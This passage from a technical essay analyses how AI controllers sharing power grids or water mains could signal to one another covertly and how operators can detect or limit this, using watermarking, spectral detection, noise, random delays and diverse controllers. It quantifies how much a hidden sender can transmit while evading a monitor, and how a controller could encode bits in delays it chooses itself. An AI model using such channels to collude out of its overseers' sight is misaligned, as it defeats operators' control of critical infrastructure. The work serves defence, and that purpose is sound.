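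*Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) describes a test of this idea with five meanings and ten signals. The most common meaning came up 44% of the time, and each signal used a different amount of energy. The accurate code that uses the least energy pairs the most common meaning with the lowest-energy signal, the second most common with the second lowest, and so on. The researchers trained five sender-receiver pairs separately and found that penalising energy use was important for learning codes that work between agents that had not trained together.

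The method requires all the agents to know the cost of each action, as *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) states explicitly. Controllers that regulate the same main to the same standard may meet this requirement without contacting each other. The code would still be hard to use, because the least costly signals are also the weakest and most easily lost in noise.

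### Hanabi partners that trained apart

The card game Hanabi is a common test of how well a learned code works with strangers. Players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour. They can see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on hints about colour or number. Agents that train together can give a hint a private meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play its leftmost card.

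In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the networks and random starting points. They compared how well each agent scored when paired with its training partner and when paired with the other 11 agents.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
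| Standard, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents in the first row played almost perfectly with their own partners but failed almost completely with strangers, although all had learned the same game by the same method. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

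Other-Play prevents many such codes by relabelling the game at random during training. One agent may see blue where its partner sees red, so a private meaning for "blue" stops working. In a simpler game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and each gets 1 point if they choose the same one. They match a tenth of the time, so they average 0.1 points. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, agents trained in the ordinary way still choose among the other nine, and strangers average 0.11. Agents trained with Other-Play all choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

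A code can fail in a new group even after this kind of training. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners, 17.36 with agents from other training runs and 12.18 with bots that imitate people, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). Off-belief learning trains each agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so the agent can't read hidden meanings into them. This considerably narrowed the gap between scores with training partners and scores with unfamiliar partners.

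Small differences in how teams write their software may matter less. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, used 11 versions of the code to train Other-Play agents on Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one. But all 11 versions used Other-Play, and agreeing on a training method is a form of prior agreement.

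Hanabi is harder for strangers than a simple physical code would be, because its players need to agree on many meanings. With two states and two signals, there are only two perfect codes. Strangers match by chance half the time, and if A already uses a perfect code, B can identify it from one confirmed success. With four states and four signals there are 24 perfect codes, and with 16 of each, the largest set of symbols considered for power talk, there are about 21 trillion. Controllers without a common origin are therefore much more likely to find a code for a single yes-or-no fact than one for detailed messages.

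### Copies of one model

Systems can form a code most easily when they share an origin. If two controllers learned a convention through joint training, an operator who installs copies of them elsewhere installs the convention too. This can make a large difference. In the first row of the Hanabi table, agents scored nearly ten times as much with their training partners as with agents they had not trained with.

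Copies of a language model have a weaker version of the same advantage. They have not practised the task together, but they may prefer the same code. If each copy independently follows one of two codes with probability q, the copies match with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

At q = 0.9 they match 82% of the time, and at q = 0.5 they match only half the time, as strangers do. The light is worth using in the cat-and-dog game only if a model favours one code at least 85% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was consistent enough, but many models were not.

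Knowing about a shared origin can make coordination worse. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. It then turned the light on whichever animal it saw. The models behaved as if a copy would share their idea of the natural code, although their own choices were not consistent enough to justify that.

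Different models trained on much of the same text may also share conventions, such as putting A before C and 1 before 2. These conventions probably help most when one code is much more obvious than the others, and the cat-and-dog results suggest that they help little when two codes seem equally natural.

An operator can check whether two controllers depend on a private convention by replacing one with a version trained separately for the same job. If performance falls sharply, as it did in Hanabi, the original pair relied on something the replacement lacks. That could be a code or just familiarity with each other's timing, and the operator would still need the tests for learned signals to tell which. A small fall would not rule out a code, because the pair might use it for something the performance score does not measure.

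## The 2019 Florida oscillation and the detection of deliberate modulation

Somebody has to notice that a machine is varying the shared state before an operator can ask what the signal means. Grid engineers have years of experience with an easier version of this problem, in which a broken machine makes the whole grid swing at a steady rate. They call this a forced oscillation because one piece of equipment drives it, rather than the grid's own dynamics. On 11 January 2019, a power plant in Florida caused a forced oscillation that reached New England.

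### A failed connection in Florida

NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces the event to a steam turbine with a faulty voltage measurement. The turbine had a safety control that compared the steam power going in with the electrical power coming out. A large gap normally means the turbine has lost its load and may spin too fast, so the control closes a set of steam valves. The connection to a voltage sensor had failed, so the calculated output fell far below the actual output. When the gap passed 20%, the valves closed. Input and output dropped towards zero, which removed the gap, and a timer reopened the valves. The output climbed, the gap returned and the valves closed again.

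Each cycle took about four seconds, which is a frequency of 0.25 Hz. The turbine's output swung by about 200 MW from peak to trough, and power flows as far away as New England swung by about 50 MW. The oscillation lasted 18 minutes.

The swing travelled so far partly because its frequency was close to that of one of the grid's natural modes. In these modes, generators in one region speed up slightly while those in another slow down. The Eastern Interconnection, the synchronous grid that covers most of eastern North America, has a mode at 0.24 to 0.25 Hz in which Florida participates strongly. Oscillations in this mode die away quickly on their own, which limited the resonance. Even so, the voltage swing at one 230-kilovolt site grew from about 4 to 8 kilovolts while the turbine's own swing stayed constant, and NERC could not explain why.

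Control rooms across the grid noticed the swing quickly but could not find its source, and most of their software could not either. Their shared hotline was out of order, so they telephoned one another in turn and passed on some wrong information. Generators elsewhere were swinging in response, and several control rooms considered shutting down large units of their own. Staff at the Florida plant could see the valves moving but did not know why. The swing stopped only when the plant's superintendent shut the turbine down. The control rooms did not confirm the source until several hours later.

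The plant had been recording odd spikes in its output every few weeks since August 2018. They were too rare for anyone to treat as a serious fault.

### Finding a steady swing

Phasor measurement units record the size and timing of the voltage wave at many points on a grid, often 30 or 60 times a second. Each reading carries a time stamp from a common clock, so engineers can line up records from Florida and New England.

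To find a swing, software compares the readings with a sine wave at a trial frequency. It multiplies the two together, reading by reading, and adds up the products, which cancels most of the noise just as averaging does for a receiver with a known pattern. Repeating this for every frequency gives a spectrum, in which a steady swing appears as a narrow peak. With N independent readings, the peak stands above the surrounding noise by a factor of about

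Na²/(4σ²),

where a is the size of the swing either side of its average and σ is the typical size of the noise. If the swing is a tenth as large as the noise, 10,000 readings produce a peak 25 times the background, and at 30 readings a second that takes less than six minutes. It costs little not to know the frequency in advance. For the same overall risk of a false alarm, searching 5,000 frequencies takes only about twice as many readings as checking one.

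In January 2018, a generator in New England produced a swing of 15 MW from peak to trough, which is hardly visible in plots of the readings over time. *An Online Data-Driven Method to Locate Forced Oscillation Sources from Power Plants* (2022) describes a test of its method on 80 seconds of the recorded data. The spectrum gave 23 candidate frequencies, and the method correctly picked out one generator swinging at 1.59 Hz. The calculation took about two seconds. However, the researchers already knew which generator was responsible, unlike the control room operators in 2019.

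### Tracing the swing to one machine

Resonance can make a distant region swing more than a nearby one, and sometimes more than the source, so the largest swing does not reliably show where an oscillation began. In 2019 it would have led investigators toward the source, since a sensor in Miami recorded a larger swing than sensors in Georgia, Virginia and New York. But the swing in New York was slightly larger than the one in Virginia, which is much closer to Florida. In 2005, a swing of only 20 MW in Alberta set off a resonance across the whole grid of western North America, according to *Locating the source of forced oscillations in transmission power grids* (2022).

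Energy-flow methods avoid this difficulty by comparing each machine's power output with the local frequency. Suppose a plant's output is 10 MW above average whenever the frequency is high and 10 MW below average whenever it is low. The product of the two deviations is positive in both halves of the cycle, so the plant adds energy to the oscillation, like someone pushing a child's swing in the direction it is already moving. A plant with ordinary droop control does the opposite, so its product is negative and it absorbs energy from the oscillation. Engineers calculate this energy flow on each line they monitor and trace it back to its source.

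In 2021, the engineering association IEEE and the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative held a contest to compare such methods. *IEEE-NASPI Oscillation Source Location Contest* (Wang and Maslennikov, 2021) reports that 60 teams signed up and 21 submitted answers for 13 simulated events. The organisers used a 240-node model of the western grid, measured only part of it, and added noise and missing readings. In 9 of the 13 events, the largest power swing was not at the source. Energy-based methods did best, ahead of machine learning and methods built on a detailed grid model. *IEEE/NASPI Oscillation Source Location Contest* (Follum, Maslennikov and Farantatos, 2021) lists teams from General Electric and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute as joint winners.

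Wang and Maslennikov had helped develop one of the energy-based methods, so they had an interest in the result. They also searched more than a thousand simulated events for cases where the method would fail, which makes a bias in its favour less likely. The contest is good evidence that engineers can find the source of a repeating swing with imperfect data, but it did not include patterns designed to resemble noise.

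Finding the source also does not establish intent. The spectrum of the Florida swing would have looked the same if a controller had moved the valves on purpose. The evidence that it was an accident came from the plant, where engineers found the failed connection.

### A pattern that resembles noise

A sender can spread its signal over many frequencies so that none stands out. The sender in Chen and Gunduz's theory does this, because its signal looks random to anyone without the code. An observer can then only check whether the total variation is larger than it should be.

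Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, calculated how much a sender can transmit without such an observer noticing. (AWGN is additive white Gaussian noise, the same noise as in Shannon's Gaussian channel.) The sender and receiver share a secret code. The receiver and the observer each measure the signal plus their own noise, and the observer does not interfere. The observer must decide from n readings whether the sender is transmitting. It raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a transmission with probability β. Blind guessing gives α + β = 1, so the sender wants to keep the sum close to 1.

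Under their square-root law, the number of bits a sender can reliably deliver while staying hidden grows only in proportion to √n. If the sender tries to send more, then as n grows, either the observer becomes almost certain to detect the sender or the receiver can no longer decode the message reliably.

A very simple detector can impose this limit. The observer squares its readings and averages them. The expected average is σ², the power of the noise, when there is no signal, and σ² + P when there is a signal of power P. After n readings, the random error in the average is about σ²√(2/n), so the sender has to reduce P in proportion to 1/√n to stay hidden. For a weak signal, the bits per reading are proportional to P, so the total over n readings is proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n.

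The table combines the power limit in their proof with Shannon's capacity formula. It assumes that the receiver and observer have equally noisy measurements, and that the hidden sender keeps α + β at 0.9 or more.

| Readings | Time at one reading a second | Most bits, signal at a tenth of the noise power | Most bits, signal kept hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 minutes | 7 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 690 | 20 |
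| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 69,000 | 200 |

A sender that takes a hundred times as long can hide only ten times as many bits. But an observer that accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 2,800 readings for an even chance of detecting a signal with a tenth of the noise power. At one reading a second, that takes 46 minutes. The sender could deliver up to 190 bits in that time, and the reset command for smart meters needs only about 120. This kind of monitoring works better against a long exchange than against one short message.

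### Noise levels, records and secret codes in infrastructure

The detector works only if the operator knows the normal noise level very precisely. On a water main or a grid, that level changes with the hour, the weather and the equipment in use. If the operator's estimate of the noise level could be 1% wrong, a signal with 1% of the noise power is indistinguishable from an ordinary change in conditions, however long the operator listens. At one reading a second, such a signal can still carry 26 bits an hour. The length of the hidden message can then grow in proportion to time instead of the square root of time.

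An observer also needs a record of the system without a signal, and may not have one. Infrastructure controllers act all the time, and if two of them have exchanged signals since they were installed, those signals are part of what the operator regards as normal.

Other differences favour the operator. As Bash and colleagues point out, the law applies only when there is noise between the sender and the observer to hide the signal. An operator can avoid most of the noise added by the rest of the system by attaching a meter to a pump or logging every command its controller gives. If the controller follows a known rule, the operator can also recalculate what each command should have been and compare it with the logged command to reveal any deliberate addition. This is much harder with a neural network. The operator can run a second copy on the same inputs, but the copy would reproduce any signalling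 that training had built in, and nobody has a separate list of correct commands to check against.

The code may also be less secret than the law requires. An observer with the code can decode the signal exactly as the receiver does. Bash and colleagues' scheme requires fresh secret material for each message, but two controllers that learned a convention in joint training reuse it. An operator who owns both can study the receiving controller in a simulator to find which patterns change its behaviour.

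Finally, an operator of infrastructure can do more than watch, because it can disturb the system itself and check the response.

### Dynamic watermarking

Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, developed a method of this kind for sensors that may lie. Consider a trusted pump with an untrusted pressure gauge. The pressure x follows the same kind of equation as the state in Chen and Gunduz's theory:

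x[t+1] = ax[t] + bu[t] + w[t+1].

Here σ_w² is the variance of the disturbance w, and a and b are known numbers. The gauge reports z[t], which should equal x[t].

Without any defence, a gauge that sends false reports can escape detection completely. It has the pump's control rule and its own earlier reports, so it can predict what the pump will do. It can then simulate a water main, including disturbances of the right size, and report the simulated pressure. These reports are consistent with everything the pump has done.

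The defence is for the pump to add a small random term e[t], with variance σ_e², to each action. Everyone may know how large these terms typically are, but only the pump has their actual values. After each report, the pump subtracts the change that its control rule should have produced and examines what is left. It calculates the variance of this remainder twice, once after also subtracting the effect of its private signal and once without doing so. If the gauge is honest, the results should approach σ_w² and σ_w² + b²σ_e². Here are the results when b and σ_w² are 1 and σ_e² is 0.1:

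| What the gauge does | Variance with the private signal subtracted | Variance without subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the true pressure | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Invents readings with disturbances of variance 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Invents readings with disturbances of variance 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The gauge in the last row passes the second test by reporting larger, fictitious disturbances, but this makes it fail the first. Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that a gauge can pass both tests indefinitely only if the distortion it adds has an average power of zero. The private signal makes control slightly worse, raising the variance of the pressure by 10% in this example.

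The guarantee applies to an infinitely long record. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (2023) notes that certain detection is impossible in a finite time, so practical versions use statistical tests, which can be fast but carry some risk of error. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) describes checking whether the measurements correlate with the private signal. In the example, this check needs about 170 readings for an even chance of exposing a gauge with invented readings, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Comparing only the total variance would take roughly 2,800 readings. The pump has the same advantage as a receiver has over an outside observer, because it already has the pattern to be detected.

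Engineers have tried the method on a laboratory transport system and a real self-driving vehicle, according to *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020). The proofs assume a linear system that the operator has modelled accurately, so an error in the model can look like falsified gauge readings.

Watermarking is less useful against a controller that reports honestly and adds a small signal to its actions. The private signal still appears in the measurements as it should, so the correlation is normal. The controller's addition only makes the disturbance look larger. The operator is then back to comparing the total variation with its normal level, and the same uncertainty about that level applies. (The private signal does add a little noise to any message, which reduces the capacity.)

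An operator could also use a private signal to test a suspected receiver. If pump B responds to a harmless ripple in a way its job does not require, that is important evidence that B is a receiver. A lack of response tells the operator little, because B may respond only to a particular code. A random sequence of 20 high and low pressures has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given 20-step code.

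### False alarms at a thousand sites

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 sites once a minute with a test that wrongly raises an alarm once in 10,000 checks. That is 1.44 million checks and 144 false alarms a day, or about 53,000 false alarms a year. If one site does send a signal during the year and the test catches it, staff would have to pick out that alarm from about 53,000 false ones. Investigating each alarm for an hour would take 144 hours of work a day, and staff would almost never find anything.

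A stricter threshold helps if the noise follows a bell curve. To get only one false alarm a month, the operator needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 43 million, which the test can reach against such noise with a little over twice the listening time. However, sites on one grid measure nearly the same frequency, so a single accidental disturbance can set off hundreds of alarms at once. A stricter threshold does not prevent that, because the disturbance is real and the only error is in attributing it to deliberate modulation.

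### Power swings from AI training

AI training is adding many such disturbances. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) explains how they arise. Training repeats a step in which thousands of processors calculate at the same time, which takes a lot of power, then pause to exchange results, which takes less. The site's power draw therefore rises and falls with each step, typically at 0.1 to 1 Hz. Variation within the calculating phase adds faster swings, between 5 and 59 Hz. Unlike the Florida fault, these swings are part of normal operation and can continue for as long as the training does.

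The slower swings cover the range of the Eastern Interconnection's natural modes. Simulations in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations* (2025) suggest that larger sites can intensify swings across a grid, and so can spreading the sites out. Most of the sources in *A Survey on Forced Oscillations in Power System* (2016) were generators, so it made sense to check generators first, but that approach is now out of date in places with many data centres.

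Engineers can easily mistake such a swing for grid instability. In July 2025, Dominion Energy recorded swings of 10 to 15 MW at 0.4 Hz on a transmission line in Virginia, just after a nearby line went out of service. The timing suggested that the outage had made the grid unstable. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) compared the power and voltage records, an approach related to the Rensselaer team's, and traced the swings to a data centre rated at 100 MW. A 24-hour record showed that the site's load had been swinging in the same way before the outage. The swings had paused briefly just before the outage, which then redirected the site's power onto the line that engineers were watching. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a detector based only on the total energy of the swings would probably have reported instability. They found no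 relevant effect on the nearest generators.

The site's normal behaviour also kept changing. Its load swung mainly at 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and at 0.4 Hz about a year later, but the most common frequency over the whole period was 0.2 Hz. Each pattern lasted at least several days. Mishra and colleagues do not say what the computers were doing, and nothing suggests that the changes carried a message. But switching between a few frequencies is a standard way to encode data, so one could not rule out a message from a spectrum alone. The site's owner could settle the question by sharing its job schedule.

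Standard instruments can also get the frequency wrong. In October 2024, phasor measurement units at a cryptocurrency mine in Texas showed a 25 MW swing at 7.5 Hz. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, a faster recorder at the same place showed that the swing was 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The units reported 30 times a second, so they could represent swings only up to 15 Hz. Faster swings appeared at a false, lower frequency, and the units' filters had halved the size of this one. Recording the full voltage wave solves this but produces far more data, which is expensive to send and store for a thousand sites.

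In May 2026, NERC issued its most serious level of alert about computational loads, partly because of such oscillations (Cuthrell, 2026, *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*). Utilities have begun to propose limits. Chatterjee and colleagues list a proposal from American Transmission Company to cap swings faster than 0.1 Hz at 25 MW from peak to trough, and one from the Texas grid operator to forbid repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds. These limits would reduce the largest unintentional swings, making deliberate ones easier to detect. They would not prevent signalling, because the heaters that sent data across Britain drew only 3 MW and would have met both limits.

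## German solar inverters and the use of noise, random delay and diversity

An operator who cannot tell a deliberate swing from an accidental one can still limit how much information a swing carries by adding noise, delaying actions by random amounts, or installing controllers that differ from one another. Engineers already use random delays and varied settings to stop machines from acting together by accident. German engineers varied settings on a large scale when they refitted the country's solar inverters.

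### A single threshold at 50.2 Hz

Until April 2011, Germany required generators on its low-voltage networks, including solar panels, to disconnect when the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. Such generators supplied little power when engineers wrote the rules, according to *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a press release from VDE/FNN, which sets the country's technical grid rules. The threshold was meant to protect people working on the wires when a fault cuts a neighbourhood off from the main grid, because its solar panels can keep those wires live. An abnormal frequency is a sign of such a break.

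By 2011, so many panels followed the rule that it threatened the whole grid. If the frequency had crossed 50.2 Hz on a sunny day, about 9 gigawatts (GW) of German solar power could have shut down abruptly. The continental European grid had reserves to cover only 3 GW, according to the German economy ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services*. The inverters would all have reacted to one shared reading, as the data centres in Virginia did.

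If all the inverters had reconnected together during recovery, they could have pushed the frequency above 50.2 Hz again and disconnected a second time. The engineering company DNV calls this the yo-yo effect in *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, and points out that nobody could have found the problem by testing a single inverter.

The frequency very rarely gets that high, but it has happened. On 4 November 2006, the continental grid split into three parts, and one part had too much power. Its frequency rose above 50.2 Hz, and wind farms there disconnected and reconnected without coordination. ENTSO-E (2012), in *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules*, judged that the same event would have ended in a total blackout with the solar capacity of 2012. (ENTSO-E is the association of European transmission operators. The 2006 split happened late in the evening, so the judgement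 presumably applies to a similar split in daylight.)

### Spreading the threshold

In 2011, the consultancy Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart studied how to refit the existing inverters. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a presentation of the results, reports about 315,000 systems larger than 10 kW that had entered service since September 2005, with a combined capacity of about 9 GW. The study exempted small rooftop systems and estimated the cost of refitting the rest at €65 million to €175 million.

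The preferred remedy was a form of droop control, in which an inverter gradually reduces its output as the frequency rises above 50.2 Hz. Some older inverters could only switch off, so engineers gave them different shutoff thresholds. Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012) made the refit compulsory. The ordinance lists 16 thresholds between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz and requires grid companies to spread them evenly across the affected capacity. If all 9 GW had used these thresholds, each step of 0.05 Hz would have disconnected about 560 MW, and a rise to 50.4 Hz would have disconnected 2.25 GW instead of 9 GW. These inverters also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting.

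The work was slow because electricians had to visit most of the sites. The ordinance set deadlines from August 2013 for the largest systems to December 2014 for the smallest. In August 2014, pv magazine reported that only about half of the roughly 400,000 affected systems had been refitted. In December 2014, ENTSO-E expected the German and Italian programmes to last until the end of 2015, or possibly 2016 (*Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security*, 2014). *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018) describes the 50.2 Hz refit as complete. By then the solar programme had covered about 500,000 systems, including some with a related problem at low frequencies.

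In ENTSO-E's simulations of a sunny day with low demand, losing 6.3 GW of generation at 50.2 Hz made the frequency fall through the lower thresholds of other generators, which also disconnected, until automatic equipment had to cut off customers. When the loss was 4.5 GW, the frequency stabilised and no customers were cut off. After the refit, Germany still had between 2.65 and 3.35 GW of output that could disconnect at the old threshold, close to its 3.16 GW share of the continental limit.

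Döring and colleagues considered the remaining risk small because, in their simulated year, the frequency crossed 50.2 Hz only at night. However, they used weather and demand from 2015, and Germany has since added much more solar power, bringing the total to over 100 GW according to Bundesnetzagentur's *The challenge of solar peaks* (2025). Most of the recent growth should help, because European rules since 2018 have required new inverters to reduce their output gradually, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*. These inverters still respond together, but a small rise in frequency causes only a small reduction in output.

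The varied thresholds are harder to assess. VDE/FNN expected them to produce practically the same total response as a gradual reduction. Döring and colleagues were less sure, because nobody had specified how quickly each refitted inverter would switch off after reaching its threshold.

### Car chargers and refrigerators

Electric cars can cause a similar jump in demand. If 100,000 drivers set their 7 kW chargers to start when a cheap night tariff begins, demand rises by 700 MW at once. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) therefore require chargers in Great Britain to be capable of a random delay of up to 1,800 seconds, with a new delay chosen each time. *Smart charge point regulations explained*, by the manufacturer myenergi, describes a ten-minute delay in ordinary use. If the chargers' start times are spread over ten minutes, demand rises by about 70 MW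 a minute. Chargers that are helping to balance the grid are exempt, because one that waited ten minutes to stop charging after a sudden shortage would be little help.

Refrigerators that respond to the grid's frequency can synchronize even if their cycles start at different times. Suppose a million identical refrigerators each draw 100 watts while cooling. They start cooling at 5°C, stop at 3°C, and take 15 minutes to cool and 30 minutes to warm up again. To help the grid, each raises both temperatures by 1°C while the frequency is low. The table shows what happens if their cycles are evenly spread at first and the frequency is low for 15 minutes.

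| Time since the frequency fell | Refrigerators running | Total load |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | A third | 33 MW |
| 0 minutes | A sixth | 17 MW |
| 7.5 to 15 minutes | None | 0 MW |
| Just after 15 minutes, when the frequency recovers | A third | 33 MW |
| 30 minutes | All | 100 MW |

The refrigerators reduce demand when needed, but half an hour later they draw three times their normal power. That could pull the frequency down again and restart the sequence. Real refrigerators differ in size and contents, so their cycles would eventually drift apart, but perhaps not soon enough to prevent this.

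Random switching prevents refrigerators from synchronizing. Each one switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its temperature and the grid's frequency. When a million refrigerators each run a third of the time independently, their total load typically varies by only about 0.05 MW. Random switching also makes some compressors start more often and wear out sooner.

### Adding noise

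Noise reduces the capacity of any channel between controllers, including channels the operator has not discovered. Doubling the noise power at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 cuts a Gaussian channel's capacity from 0.069 to 0.035 bit per use. This would cut the maximum rate of a sender on the water main from 0.8 to 0.4 bit an hour.

Halving the rate this way makes control considerably worse. In Chen and Gunduz's model, doubling the disturbance also doubles the lowest possible control cost and increases the typical deviation from the target by 41%. Customers on the main would get less steady pressure, and staff would find it harder to notice a leak. An operator who records the added noise can subtract its effect from the monitoring data, but the customers' pressure would still vary.

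The capacity halves only if the sender's power stays the same. A limit set as a fixed percentage of lost performance allows the same signalling rate at any noise level, so the operator needs a limit in absolute units, such as metres of water pressure.

For most equipment, added noise would make the service unacceptable long before it made slow signalling useless. Cutting the signalling rate to about a hundredth requires a hundred times the noise power, which makes the typical random deviation ten times as large. A room that normally stays within 0.2°C of its target would then vary by 2°C. With that much extra noise on the water main, a patient sender could still deliver one bit about every five days, because the receiver can average its readings over a longer time.

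### Delaying actions at random

Random delay is much more effective when the sender encodes its message in the timing of its actions. Suppose a car charger's controller can start charging at any second within an hour, and another controller on the same street can detect the start from the drop in voltage. One start can then convey any of 3,600 messages, or 11.8 bits. If a separate device adds a random delay of up to ten minutes, the receiver can no longer distinguish nearby starting times. The sender can still avoid errors by choosing between starts just over ten minutes apart. Six such starts fit in the hour, so each start carries 2.6 bits. With a delay of up to half an hour, only two fit, and each start carries one bit.

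Random delay also blurs a pattern that many devices produce together. If each charger shifts its whole pattern by its own random delay of up to ten minutes, a ten-minute cycle disappears from the average total load, but a twenty-minute cycle keeps 64% of its strength and an hourly one keeps 95%. A patient sender can therefore use slower cycles, or encode its message in something the delay does not affect, such as how much power a charger draws or how long it runs.

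The controller must not choose the delay itself. If it can pick any whole number of seconds from 0 to 1,800, it can encode almost 11 bits in each choice. If the code uses every value equally often, the delays look as random as the rule requires. Random switching in refrigerators allows the same hidden signalling, because no inspector can calculate what the correct action would have been. A separate random-number generator prevents this, provided that the controller can neither influence the generator nor see the delay before deciding when to act.

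Delay suits jobs that can wait, such as charging a car overnight, but delaying every action would be dangerous. When a power station fails, batteries have to respond within seconds, and a pump may have to stop immediately if a pipe bursts. An operator can exempt emergencies from the delay, as the British rules exempt chargers that support the grid. But if a controller decides for itself what counts as an emergency, it could also skip the delay when there isn't one.

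### Installing different controllers

When machines have different settings, a single reading no longer triggers all of them. Training controllers differently also makes them less likely to share a code learned in training, since a pattern that means "reservoir low" to one may mean nothing to another. Hints similarly failed between Hanabi agents that had trained separately.

To prevent a common response, an operator has to vary whatever would cause it. The German refit changed the frequency at which some inverters switch off, but inverters with different switch-off frequencies can still run the same code. Buying from several manufacturers does not necessarily prevent a common response either. Germany's inverters came from several companies and would still have disconnected together because they all followed the same rule.

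Differences between inverters can prevent an accidental common response even when they are public. German transmission operators published a list of which version of the refit each type of inverter should get, according to the grid operators' page *System Stability Regulation*. An inverter set to disconnect at 50.6 Hz still stays connected at 50.4 Hz when others know its setting. Secrecy matters more for preventing coded communication, because a controller with an accurate model of another's software could work out how the other interprets a pattern.

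Controllers that keep learning can learn to coordinate despite their diversity, as the urn players did in Lewis's signalling game. An operator can slow this by turning off learning while the controllers are in service, or by occasionally replacing one with a different design. But a controller that has stopped learning cannot adapt to a worn pump or a new pattern of demand, and staff will at first have little experience with each replacement.

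Diversity can also weaken coordination that the operator wants. In the beer game, copies of one trained model ran the supply chain at a lower cost than models trained separately for each role. A fleet with many designs is also harder to test. A fault in a design that runs at only a few sites would affect fewer sites, but it might take years to appear.

### Ramp limits and storage

A ramp limit restricts how fast a machine may change its output. ENTSO-E recommends that small generators reconnecting after a disturbance increase their output by no more than 20% of their maximum power per minute. If an operator applied this limit at all times, to decreases as well as increases, a controller could not produce large, fast swings. Storage absorbs swings before they reach the shared system. The table compares ramp limits and storage. Its last column gives the energy capacity a battery needs to cancel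 a swing of 5 MW either side of the average, ignoring losses.

| Time for one full swing | Largest swing under the ramp limit, peak to trough | Storage needed to cancel a 5 MW swing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.7% of maximum power | 4.4 kWh |
| 1 minute | 10% | 27 kWh |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 265 kWh |
| 1 day | 100% | 38 MWh |

The ramp limit and storage do little to block slow signals. A controller that takes ten minutes over each swing can still use its full range under the ramp limit, and cancelling a daily swing takes more than 8,000 times as much storage as cancelling a ten-second swing of the same amplitude.

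A ramp limit also slows equipment down in emergencies. At 20% a minute, a battery needs five minutes to go from zero to full power, but after a large fault the frequency can reach a dangerous level in seconds. Storage avoids this problem if it is connected between the controller and the shared system only during normal operation. But energy set aside for smoothing may be unavailable as backup, and the battery needs its own controller, which could also send signals. Storage also hides useful cues, since a tank between pump A and the main would conceal a gradual loss of pressure and leave pump B less time to take over.

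### Coarser measurements

An operator can give each controller less precise readings, but noise often lets small signals through anyway. For example, a receiver may be able to tell only whether a reading is above or below normal. When the signal is high, noisy readings fall above normal slightly more often than below it, and the receiver can detect the difference by counting. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, this receiver gets 0.045 bit per reading, about two-thirds of what it would get from a perfectly precise gauge.

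Coarse readings block a signal better when there is little noise. In the pair of adjoining offices, a 12-hour heating cycle in one moved the air temperature in the other by 0.24°C. A thermostat that reads in whole degrees would not register this change if the temperature stayed well within one step. Added noise could help the receiver by occasionally carrying the temperature across a step, so combining the two countermeasures could work less well than using coarse readings alone.

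The loss of precision makes regulation worse. A pump controller that receives only a low-pressure signal cannot distinguish a small dip from a burst pipe, so it will respond too strongly to one or too weakly to the other. The operator could use a precise gauge for emergency protection and the coarse one for ordinary control, as long as the protection acts independently.

### Sharing less equipment

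Of these measures, only separating the equipment can reduce the capacity to zero, but separated systems can no longer support each other. When the European grid split in 2006, the part short of power could no longer draw on the surplus elsewhere, and automatic equipment cut off almost 19 GW of demand.

Two grids can be partly separated and still give each other some support through a direct-current link, which carries power without tying their frequencies together. A pattern in one grid's frequency then does not automatically appear in the other's. But the link's controls must not respond to frequency, which reduces the help one grid can provide in an emergency. The link can also fail. ENTSO-E's simulated collapse at 50.2 Hz starts with a sudden loss of 2 GW of demand, which could happen if the link from France to Britain failed while exporting power.

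## How much information a joint harmful action would need

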